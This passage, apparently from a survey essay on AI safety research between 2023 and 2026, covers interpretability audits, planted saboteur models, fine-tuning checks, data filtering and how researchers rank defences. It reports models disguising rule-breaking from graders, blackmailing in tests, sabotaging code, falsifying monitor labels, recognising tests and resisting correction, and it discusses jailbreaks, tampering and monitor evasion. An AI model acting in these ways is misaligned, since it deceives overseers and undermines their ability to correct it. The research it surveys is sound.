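$$\frac{0.1\times0.41}{0.1\times0.41+0.9}\approx4.4\%$$

On the hardest group of models, where tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, the chance that all ten guesses are wrong would fall only to 8%. Even this is optimistic, because a real auditor has no answer key for checking which of the ten guesses is right.

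### Audits before release

Anthropic has used interpretability in its decisions about new models, mostly to diagnose behaviour. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes Activation Oracles and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that the company's researchers also used. One language model describes an internal state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the method doesn't require examples with known answers.

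During the Opus 4.6 audit, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. An interpretability tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's native language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool found signs that the model had broken a rule and disguised it to mislead its grader, though its written output didn't mention this plan. The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means.

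A developer may still release a model after a worrying interpretability finding. Anthropic released Mythos 5 even though its June 2026 system card says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

Anthropic has tested its behavioural audits more directly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human auditor correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur, because averages over thousands of conversations hid the worst cases. The saboteurs made no special effort to hide, so the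 result shows only that the audit can catch fairly open sabotage.

### Checking a harmless fine-tune

Suppose the company retrains its purchasing agent on old invoices and supplier emails so that it writes better order summaries. Nothing in the data is harmful. Before training, the developer saves the weights and records four things:

1. How often the agent withholds a safety report in 4,000 simulated purchases, including unfamiliar ones.
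2. Its internal states on those cases and on ordinary text.
3. The accuracy of a probe that detects when a product could injure someone.
4. How often the agent withholds a report when software removes the probe's direction from its internal states.

The last measurement tests whether disclosure depends causally on the agent's representation of injury. It does if withholding rises sharply when the software removes the direction that represents injury, but hardly changes when it removes a random direction. The developer also trains a second copy on unrelated text to measure how much these figures change after any training at all.

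After training, the developer repeats the measurements, refits the probe and uses the new direction for the removal test. Here are two possible outcomes, with invented figures.

| Measurement | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports withheld | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy of old probe | 96% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy of refitted probe | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Reports withheld with direction removed | 35% | 33% | 2% |

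In both outcomes the agent passes its ordinary tests, and the refitted probe shows that it still represents the danger. In A, disclosure still depends on that representation, which has only moved. In B, disclosure now depends on something else, possibly a reporting template copied from the invoices, which the agent might not use in an unfamiliar case. If the result is B, the developer should hold the release until it knows what the agent now relies on.

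B could be a false alarm, since a behaviour with several independent causes would also survive the removal of one. A doesn't rule out a new harmful goal elsewhere in the model, so the developer should also run a model diff and an audit. The diff is expected to show changes related to invoices, but signs of concealment should also stop the release. Traces of the invoices might be strong enough to hide a smaller side effect.

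A clear rise in withheld reports would be enough to stop the release without any internal evidence, but small rises are hard to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* examines whether an increase in misalignment from 0.4% to 0.9% is real, and how large a change a study could have missed. With 1,000 cases per version, the counts would be about 4 and 9, a gap that chance could easily produce. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 4,000 cases per version.

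### Planted behaviours and natural ones

The evidence for most of these methods comes only from behaviours that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that models with planted behaviours may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged gradually in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that behavioural audits succeeded more often on models that readily described their planted bias, so how researchers build a test model strongly affects the result.

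The Opus 4.6 findings are better evidence in this respect, because nobody planted the faulty examples that made the model switch languages. But we can't tell from a few successful diagnoses how many natural problems the same tools missed. Behavioural audits have the same limitation, though they can at least compare versions of a model on realistic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues did this, and their broader audits found problems that narrower tests had missed.

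### When a model recognises the test

A fine-tuned model may behave better in tests because it has become better at recognising them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Anthropic's blackmail test on Opus 4.6. The model did not blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test, but descriptions of its internal states included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether signs that it recognised a test changed as expected. These signs were more common in tests than in real use, and making a scenario more realistic reduced them. Interpretability has an advantage here over behavioural auditing, which can usually detect such suspicion only when the model writes it down. A developer comparing two versions of a model should measure test recognition in both, since better behaviour means less if recognition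 also rose.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognizes that it is being tested and relies largely on evaluators from the same model family, which may share the model's assumptions. The model used to describe internal states may have the same weakness, because it starts as a copy of the model it examines.

### After a failed check

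Detecting that a value is missing doesn't restore it, but a check can help by locating the cause, as when Anthropic's researchers traced the language switching to faulty data. A developer can also subtract a persona vector while the model runs, or use a probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that training on probe scores balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO or steering, with fewer examples.

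Training against a probe makes it a less trustworthy check, because the model may learn to satisfy the probe without changing the behaviour. The same paper reports refitting its probes as the model changes to keep the signal informative. A developer could also keep some probes and audits out of the repair. For the purchasing agent, a simpler remedy is for the company to discard the new version, return to the saved weights and write its order summaries some other way.

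## How research agendas changed between 2023 and 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, much of the new safety work moved from strengthening refusals to changing what models learn before post-training. The discovery that safety training is shallow caused part of this shift. It started work on deeper refusals and gave researchers a reason to protect open models by filtering their training data. But models' growing abilities better explain why filtering grew quickly in 2025, and the 2026 work on values was mostly a response to misbehaving agents.

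### Telling a cause from a coincidence

If findings that safety training is shallow redirected research, the new work should have started after those findings, and the researchers should give them as a reason. Timing alone is weak evidence because much else changed in AI over the same years. Stated reasons are better evidence when they explain a choice of method. For example, a team that filters biology text out of its training data because a few steps of fine-tuning would undo a refusal has made a choice that depends on the finding. A general remark that refusals are fragile is weaker evidence because almost any safety paper can open with one.

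New teams and funding calls show that an organisation took a problem seriously enough to fund work on it, though the reason is rarely clear from their names. All this evidence is weaker if something else would have caused the same change.

### The order of events

In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. In 2024, researchers traced refusals to the first few tokens of a reply and to a single direction in a model's activations. The first repairs, including recovery examples, circuit breakers and TAR, also date from 2024. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* filtered hazardous biology out of pretraining data, and Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about weapons. Alignment pretraining and model spec midtraining, which teach values before post-training, became prominent in 2026.

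However, most of these ideas are older than the sequence suggests. Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining in 2023, the same year as the fine-tuning attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also trace the idea of training a model under simulated tampering to 2023 in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

Anthropic's dated list of its alignment posts shows a similar overlap. The company was training models on a written constitution by December 2022. In January 2025 it tested whether documents that merely discuss cheating on rewards make a model cheat, and in April it used synthetic documents to change what models believe. Model spec midtraining, from May 2026, seems to combine the older ideas of a written constitution and synthetic documents. Work on removing knowledge also continued as work on values grew, and Anthropic published its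 removable knowledge modules two months later.

The 2024 work on token depth had the clearest direct influence, though on a narrow set of studies. *A2D* and the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues all built on it, and probably no one would have designed them without it.

### The reasons that published agendas give

Research agendas are a broader test than individual papers because they show what people thought others should work on. Four of them cover a good part of the field. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* appeared in January 2025. Open Philanthropy (2025), the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, described 21 areas where it wanted proposals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of work into about 70 agendas and gives a "theory of change" for most of them. The fourth is the survey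 of open-model safeguards by Casper and colleagues.

The table counts the items whose stated reason includes the ease with which people can bypass or undo safety training or unlearning.

| Agenda | Items | Items that give this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 15 directions | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 research areas | 3 |
| Arb Research, 2025 | about 70 agendas | 3 |
| Casper and colleagues, 2026 | 5 categories | 3 |

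None of the four gives token depth as a reason. The sample is small, and deciding what counts takes judgement. A looser count would include Arb Research's entry on safeguards around the model, which are meant to work even if the model has weaknesses. Still, shallowness is a leading reason only in the survey about open models.

Anthropic's two directions concern jailbreaks and unlearning, which the company called "largely unsolved". It also described its measurements of alignment as "relatively surface-level", the same words Qi and colleagues had used about safety training. Anthropic was fairly optimistic about generalisation. It observed that leading models usually behave well even when given unusual prompts, and suggested that this might be because they adopt the character of a helpful assistant.

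The list had no heading for teaching values in pretraining or for tamper resistance. Anthropic called it a "tasting menu", not a complete agenda, so the omission doesn't show that nobody there was interested in these topics. But if the findings of 2023 and 2024 had made them obvious priorities, the list would probably have included them.

In Open Philanthropy's call, the three areas are jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, alternatives to adversarial training, and robust unlearning. (Adversarial training trains a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them.) The funder marked the first two among its seven favourites. It wanted alternatives to adversarial training because, it said, the method generalises poorly and damages general ability, and it cited circuit breakers as a promising alternative. It asked for methods that improve a single model's worst behaviour and excluded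 systems that add monitors around the model, because attackers or the model itself might learn to evade the monitors. This reasoning is close to an argument for deeper safety training.

The call set a demanding test for unlearning. An attacker receives the model's weights and some of the facts that the developer tried to remove, and tries to recover the rest. If the attacker succeeds, the knowledge was still in the weights. The call cited model theft as one reason for this test, so concern about removable safeguards wasn't limited to models that developers publish.

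The same call mentions the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues for a different purpose, as a possible sign that editing internal states can change behaviour across more situations than fine-tuning can. Interpretability researchers may see a useful tool in a finding that safeguards researchers see as a weakness.

Arb Research cites the fact that safety training can be removed as a reason for three agendas: protecting open models, filtering data, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning. But it also lists "alignment is a superficial feature" among the assumptions under which ordinary post-training might succeed. On this optimistic reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, good behaviour needs only a small change to a pretrained model. Post-training may then be enough to produce it, which gives researchers a reason to continue with that approach.

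Casper and colleagues argue most directly that the shallowness of safety training calls for a change of method. They cite *LIMA*, among other papers, as evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and add that such knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. They conclude that changes to the training data could give a model safer knowledge and tendencies. Three of their five categories, with ten of the 16 open problems, deal with tampering. These categories cover choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, and testing models after tampering.

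These reasons are informative but not independent, because in the survey Casper and O'Brien are partly explaining a direction they had already chosen when they worked together on *Deep Ignorance*.

### Teams, staff and money

In February 2025, Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team to reduce risks after a model's release. By late 2025, OpenAI had a team called Pretraining Safety, according to Arb Research's list of laboratory teams. Doubts about post-training could explain both teams, but so could more dangerous products or a larger staff.

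Arb Research estimated how many people worked on each agenda between December 2024 and November 2025. Post-training had more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense", far more than any other response to shallowness.

| Line of work | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards around the model | more than 100 | 6 |
| Unlearning and related ways to remove knowledge | 10–50 | 18 |
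| Data filtering | 10–50 | 4 |
| Effects of stories about AI in training data | 1–10 | 4 |

These figures are rough guesses from public information, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be a counting error. Two years after the first fine-tuning attacks, most people working on making models behave well were still doing it in post-training.

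The 2025 edition of the review introduced a section called "Better data", which includes filtering and the study of stories about AI. The reviewers evidently thought there was now enough of this work to group together. The growth of the review is poorer evidence of a shift. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had about 300 links and was based on about an hour of work per entry. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, but Arb Research attributes the increase partly to looking harder.

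Funding came later and from fewer sources. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals had no area for teaching values in pretraining or for protecting open models against tampering. Arb Research described the funding for research on AI stories as "unclear, niche". By 2026 Open Philanthropy seemed willing to fund such work, since Geodesic Research expected a grant from it, but the expected grant doesn't show that findings about refusals had persuaded the funder.

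Developers of open models were slower to change. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Researchers had shown in 2023 that this test was necessary, but their findings were not enough to make it common practice by 2025.

### Dangerous abilities and stronger open models

In 2023, someone who removed a model's refusals gained a system that could do little serious damage. Suppose fine-tuning defeated a safeguard 99% of the time both then and in 2025, but the resulting harm grew tenfold. Expected harm would also grow tenfold, even though nobody had learned anything new about the safeguard. If the safeguard had failed only 1% of the time, the same increase in danger would have added far less expected harm. Shallow safety training and dangerous abilities can therefore both be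 necessary for research agendas to change, with the abilities determining when the change happens.

The topics researchers chose support this account. The main filtering experiments of 2025 removed information about biology and weapons, which fits a concern about a few catastrophic abilities. Anthropic likewise wrote that unlearning was becoming more urgent because models were improving in biology and coding.

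Dangerous abilities don't explain why researchers chose filtering, because a company with closed weights could respond to them with classifiers, as Anthropic did in February 2025. Classifiers can't protect an open model, so the case for filtering its training data depends on the finding that ordinary safety training doesn't survive retraining.

The spread of open models made that case more pressing. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and note that developers of closed models were reporting that their models were close to critical risk thresholds. People were also removing safeguards in practice, which would have given researchers a reason to act even without the laboratory findings. Thousands of open text models had been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open image generators had become the most common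 tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Open models also made the research easier. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Some of the growth in work on open models may therefore be due to better access, as well as to researchers' worries. But neither explains Anthropic's work on values, which it did for Claude, whose weights are closed.

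### Misbehaving agents and synthetic documents

Kutasov and colleagues began that work with a more specific aim, to find out why Claude models blackmailed engineers in tests and how to stop it. In its summary, Anthropic describes their project as a study of how well safety training generalises, and it describes model spec midtraining similarly. Failure to generalise to unfamiliar situations is one sense of "shallow", and in that sense findings of shallowness did influence this work. There is much less evidence that the fragility of refusals influenced it.

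Concern about agents was already growing when Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it cared more about misbehaviour nobody had asked for than about harmful requests that got past a model's refusals. It also said it preferred studies of agents. In July 2026, Anthropic published cases of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring.

Researchers also pursue alignment pretraining because they worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, which Arb Research lists as a separate agenda. This worry would remain even if nobody could remove a model's refusals. It also explains why researchers would edit training data about AI in particular, which a general worry about weak post-training does not explain.

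Synthetic documents made the values work practical by 2026, since no team of human writers could have produced as many as Tice and colleagues used. Falling prices may also have helped, but none of the four agendas lists them as a reason. The evidence for the role of synthetic documents is stronger, because Anthropic experimented with them before using them to teach values. The availability of this technique doesn't explain why researchers wanted to do the work.

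### Work that carried on

Much safety research continued as before. Anthropic's list includes 11 posts from 2024, none about changing pretraining. Two of the 37 posts from 2025 dealt with removing knowledge through pretraining, and three of the 19 from the first seven months of 2026 dealt with pretraining or midtraining. The share rose from zero to about 16%, but the counts are small, and a company's blog reflects what it chooses to publish.

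About half of the 2026 posts were about auditing, monitoring or attacks designed to expose failures. Anthropic had been publishing tests for sabotage since 2024. It ran its first experiment on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors in November 2022, and in April 2026 it had AI agents investigate the same problem. In 2023 and again in 2025, it studied whether models' written reasoning is faithful.

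Interpretability researchers also kept their own priorities. Arb Research's review lists 44 papers and posts on methods that break internal states into features people can name, more than for any other interpretability agenda. It lists nine on comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, the interpretability agenda that Arb Research links most directly to superficial safety training.

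## Why researchers rank the options differently

Researchers can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about what to do next, because the results don't show which threat matters most. They also disagree about whether capable open models are inevitable, how much time remains, what developers will do without outside pressure, and whether anyone can measure how deep a model's safety goes. Another worry is that if developers teach a model the wrong values, deep training will make the mistake harder to correct.

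### The options side by side

No option works well in all three earlier test cases: a criminal using a closed service, a person who has the model's weights, and a purchasing agent that withholds a safety report with no attacker involved.

| Option | User of a closed service | Holder of the weights | Agent with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained deeper into the reply | Good against prefilling, mixed elsewhere | Little, since retraining undoes them | Untested |
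| Values taught in pretraining or midtraining | Little evidence | Little, since contrary training undoes them | Large gains in some tests, none in others |
| Hazardous data filtered out | Useful unless tools or prompts supply the knowledge | Raises the cost of misuse, but not by much | None where harm needs no special knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | Not designed for this | Weak in independent tests | Not designed for this |
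| Closed and secured weights | Allow the developer to add other protections | Strong until a theft or a comparable open model | Only the option of withdrawing the model |
| Outer safeguards | Strongest results, though some attacks succeed | None | Partial |
| Interpretability and audits | Indirect | None after release | Find some problems, can't rule out others |

Outer safeguards have the best result in the table, so someone who runs a closed service will rank them highly. Someone worried about published weights will rank them lower, because people who download the model can run it without them.

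### How the threat changes the ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of threat. Let $w_i$ be the share of total risk that comes from source $i$, and $e_{ij}$ the fraction of that risk that option $j$ removes. The option then removes

$$R_j=\sum_i w_i e_{ij}$$

of the total. In the next table, the first three columns of figures give the assumed effects. The last three give the total risk removed under different splits between weight holders, service users and the model's own conduct, in that order.

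| Option | Weight holders | Service users | Own conduct | Split 60/20/20 | Split 20/60/20 | Split 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 40% | 10% | 0% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Outer safeguards | 0% | 50% | 10% | 12% | 32% | 16% |
| Midtraining | 5% | 10% | 30% | 11% | 13% | 21% |

Filtering's 26%, for example, is 60% of 40 plus 20% of 10. Each option ranks first under one of the splits, even though its effectiveness against each threat stays the same. A researcher who finds the three splits equally plausible would choose outer safeguards, which remove 20% on average, compared with about 17% for filtering and 15% for midtraining.

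Researchers who agree about the threat may still disagree about how well an option works. If filtering removed only 15% of the risk from weight holders, its total under the first split would fall to 11%. Outer safeguards would then lead with 12%, even though they do nothing about the largest source of risk.

The options can also be combined. If their effects are independent, filtering and outer safeguards remove 55% of the risk from service users, because filtering leaves 90% of it and the safeguards halve what is left. Under the first split, this pair removes 37% of all risk, filtering and midtraining remove about 36%, and all three remove 45%. Outer safeguards and midtraining are therefore nearly tied as the second choice after filtering, and a difference in cost could easily decide between them.

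Large developers can spread their effort across several subjects. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic published work on removable knowledge modules, on teaching values and on the blind spots of monitoring systems. A small research group usually has to pick one subject, so its choice depends more on its view of the threat.

### A disagreement about filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company didn't choose filtering training data as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. He accepted that a well-filtered model would be of little use to someone who jailbroke it or stole its weights. But he said removing only text directly about weapons had fairly small effects, and removing enough to make a real difference would probably also remove a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry. He preferred Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic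 can update as new attacks appear.

Wei's best argument concerns agents that do their own research. Even with a perfect filter, a model can read about a subject and reason about what it finds. To prevent that, a developer has to train the model not to look for dangerous information, or monitor it as it works. If either method were reliable, the developer might not need the filter.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Wei's explanation for discussion. Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied by asking how thorough Anthropic's filter was, whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and what it had replaced the removed text with. In his own project, replacing the flagged documents with more general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

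He also proposed a way to avoid the loss to science. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered text and offer it to nearly everyone, then train a copy on the withheld material for registered specialists, without paying for a second pretraining run.

O'Brien's best reply was that companies can debate this trade-off only because their closed models have other protections. Training and monitoring, Wei's alternatives to a filter, don't protect a downloaded model. So the two men ranked filtering differently partly because they had different situations in mind. They still disagree about whether a narrow filter can work in a frontier model, and neither side has published a test at that scale. O'Brien said a shortage of compute had kept his collaborators from studying how filtering scales.

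### If capable open models are inevitable

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become much less satisfied with filtering. He still thought it made dangerous knowledge harder to acquire, but worried that his paper had been too optimistic and that companies might treat the method as a complete solution despite the known ways around it.

He also withdrew his 2025 argument that a model with search tools gives little extra help to someone who could do the searching themselves. He changed his mind because models had become more useful, not because he had learned anything new about filters. He now thinks he was judging by the chatbots of the time. He can program, yet agents that run his experiments around the clock still save him an enormous amount of work. An attacker who could find and read the papers alone might benefit just as much.

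O'Brien now wants developers of open models to invest immediately in tamper-resistant methods that stop a model from learning dangerous material later or using it when it appears in a prompt. He thinks this requires new science and that scaling up known techniques won't be enough. Independent testers have broken most of the existing defences, so the investment might produce nothing. But if very capable open models are certain to appear and nothing else can protect them, even a small chance of success may be worth a lot.

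Researchers who expect governments or companies to stop the release of the most dangerous weights would rank work on protecting open models much lower, as would those who doubt that developers would use the results. If five companies publish equally capable models and only four remove the same hazardous knowledge, attackers will download the fifth company's model. A method for protecting open models therefore helps most if nearly every leading developer adopts it. Until then, the months before open models catch up with closed ones may be better spent preparing likely victims.

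### How much time remains

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay by Samuel Bowman, makes the case for acting quickly with imperfect tools. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay concerns early artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Bowman meant systems as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. He thought systems able to automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away.

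His plan is to fine-tune a model, audit it at several points by many different methods, and look for the cause of any sign of misalignment. The developer then rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and looks for a cause again if there is a serious warning.

Bowman believes that ordinary alignment methods could fail but can probably succeed. He doubts that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict which attempts will work, but he thinks known techniques can probably detect dangerous misalignment before it does irreversible harm. Given these judgements and the short time available, better detection would be worth more than a deeper science of alignment.

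Bowman's best evidence was that almost nobody had seen a naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker than it sounds, because a problem that every test missed would be unlikely to be recorded. The later audit results are not especially reassuring either, since the best tools found planted behaviours only about 59% of the time. Bowman would reply that he never meant to rely on one tool. He argued that about half a dozen good methods together would be very hard for a model of this kind to evade.

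Repeated attempts create another difficulty, which Bowman acknowledges. Let $m$ be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model, and $e$ the chance that such a model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

$$\frac{me}{me+(1-m)}$$

If half of training attempts produce a misaligned model ($m=50\%$) and the audits miss 5% of those models ($e=5\%$), a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned, and the developer needs about two attempts on average. If $m$ is 95%, that chance rises to about 49%, and it takes about ten attempts. The same audits therefore give far less assurance when alignment is hard, and a long series of failures should make a developer doubt the model that finally passes. The true chance could be higher, because each change to the training may increase $e$ by teaching the model to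 evade the audits. Bowman thinks that six excellent methods might keep working for thousands of rounds, but that two or three might fail after only a few.

He doesn't expect the plan to work for systems far better than people at reasoning about AI safety. He hopes the earlier systems will have done much of the research by then. Someone who expects AI to advance more slowly has less reason to accept these limits and more reason to fund studies of pretraining, which take longer but might explain why a model behaves well.

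Careful assessment also takes time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release a new version in October. A developer on that schedule has to do a lighter assessment or wait longer between releases.

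### Whether anyone can measure depth

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence about a model's general conduct: fixed tests for known problems, observations from real work, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. For example, the agents have found models that used other people's credentials and models that invented replacement records without telling the user.

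One of the company's studies found that models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. One might expect the opposite if the models behaved well to pass tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

A test may correctly show which of two models is safer but give the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both. That may be enough for a researcher comparing two training methods, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how often it will cause harm. This difference explains some of the disagreement about midtraining, because the experiments give fairly good evidence that training on particular documents can improve a model, but much weaker evidence that the improved model is safe.

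People who doubt the measurements have reason to prefer protections that limit what a misaligned model can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it isolates models in training from the internet and monitors them. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access, so the ranking can change during the development of a single model.

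Outside assessors could make the measurements more credible. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo will check four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developer.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
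4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim could be true while another is false, so together they are more informative than a single alignment score. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of access similar to an employee's.

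### What developers will do without outside pressure

Researchers outside the leading companies can do the most good in areas those companies would otherwise neglect. Monitoring may not be one of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored. An outside group could hardly match that amount of computing, though it could look for attacks that the monitors miss.

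The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term for an organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries where accidents can kill people have long relied on such arguments.

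The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They also call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders and investigations of serious incidents. The best argument for this approach is that a developer has to account for the whole risk instead of relying on its favourite method. If the model's values are uncertain, the developer has to explain how containment would limit the damage and, if containment might fail, how quickly someone would notice.

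In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers OpenAI's list of precautions a large improvement but doubts that full compliance would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. The blogger would also count a model's attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would make the incident record more useful, because successful containment could otherwise hide a decline in the model's alignment.

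The guidelines also have a narrower purpose than some of the other proposals. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use of the finished model. They address the model's own conduct during training, so someone worried about open weights has no reason to rank data filtering lower because of them.

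It is hard to know how much of this work companies would do unprompted. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a company that acts after a public failure might not have acted without one. Written policies also give limited assurance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads Anthropic's 2026 policy as a plan the company can change at any time, not a set of commitments.

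Competition gives companies a reason to skimp on expensive precautions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Researchers who expect little from voluntary action may prefer methods cheap enough for a company under competitive pressure to adopt, or work on laws that would require the expensive ones.

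### Values that are hard to correct

Most arguments for deeper safety training assume that the developer has taught the right values. If the developer has made a mistake, deeper training makes that mistake harder to correct. An AI purchasing agent might learn to respect confidentiality so firmly that it withholds safety reports from the people who need them, and keeps doing so after its developer tries to retrain it.

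Let $q$ be the chance that the values contain a serious error, $B$ the benefit of making good values durable and $C$ the extra harm from making bad ones durable. Greater depth is worthwhile on average only if

$$(1-q)B>qC,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{B}{B+C}$$

If a lasting error would do nine times as much harm as lasting good values would prevent, the developer needs to be more than 90% sure that the values are right before making them permanent. That confidence has to come from testing, so someone who distrusts the tests should be more cautious about doing so.

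Bowman's plan depends on being able to correct mistakes. A developer can undo fine-tuning fairly cheaply, but may have to repeat a far more expensive pretraining run if the problem began there. The developer of a frontier model would then have a strong incentive to call the problem minor.

This worry has good answers. A developer that keeps earlier copies of the weights can return to one of them, however firmly the finished model's values are fixed. Deep safety training also doesn't have to prevent everyone from changing the model. The protections a company builds into its fine-tuning service stop customers from removing refusals but leave the company free to change them. Such selective protection is much harder with open weights, because whatever lets the developer retrain the model may let a criminal do the same.

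A developer could also try to make acceptance of correction one of the values it teaches most deeply. OpenAI already includes responsiveness to human oversight in its definition of alignment. If this worked, the model's other values could be durable and the developer could still change them. But the developer would be relying heavily on one trait, and a model that had learned to accept correction only when it expected supervision might pass the tests for that trait.

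The earliest training raises a related concern. One reader of *Alignment Pretraining* argued that documents about good AI systems might remove the early signs of misalignment without removing its cause, which would make the danger harder to see. On this view, a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to seek power but may not act on it until it has a real opportunity. The researchers hope instead that a good starting point will make later training less likely to produce a character that only pretends to be aligned. We can't tell from tests with small models which view is right, because those models have no real opportunity to seek power.
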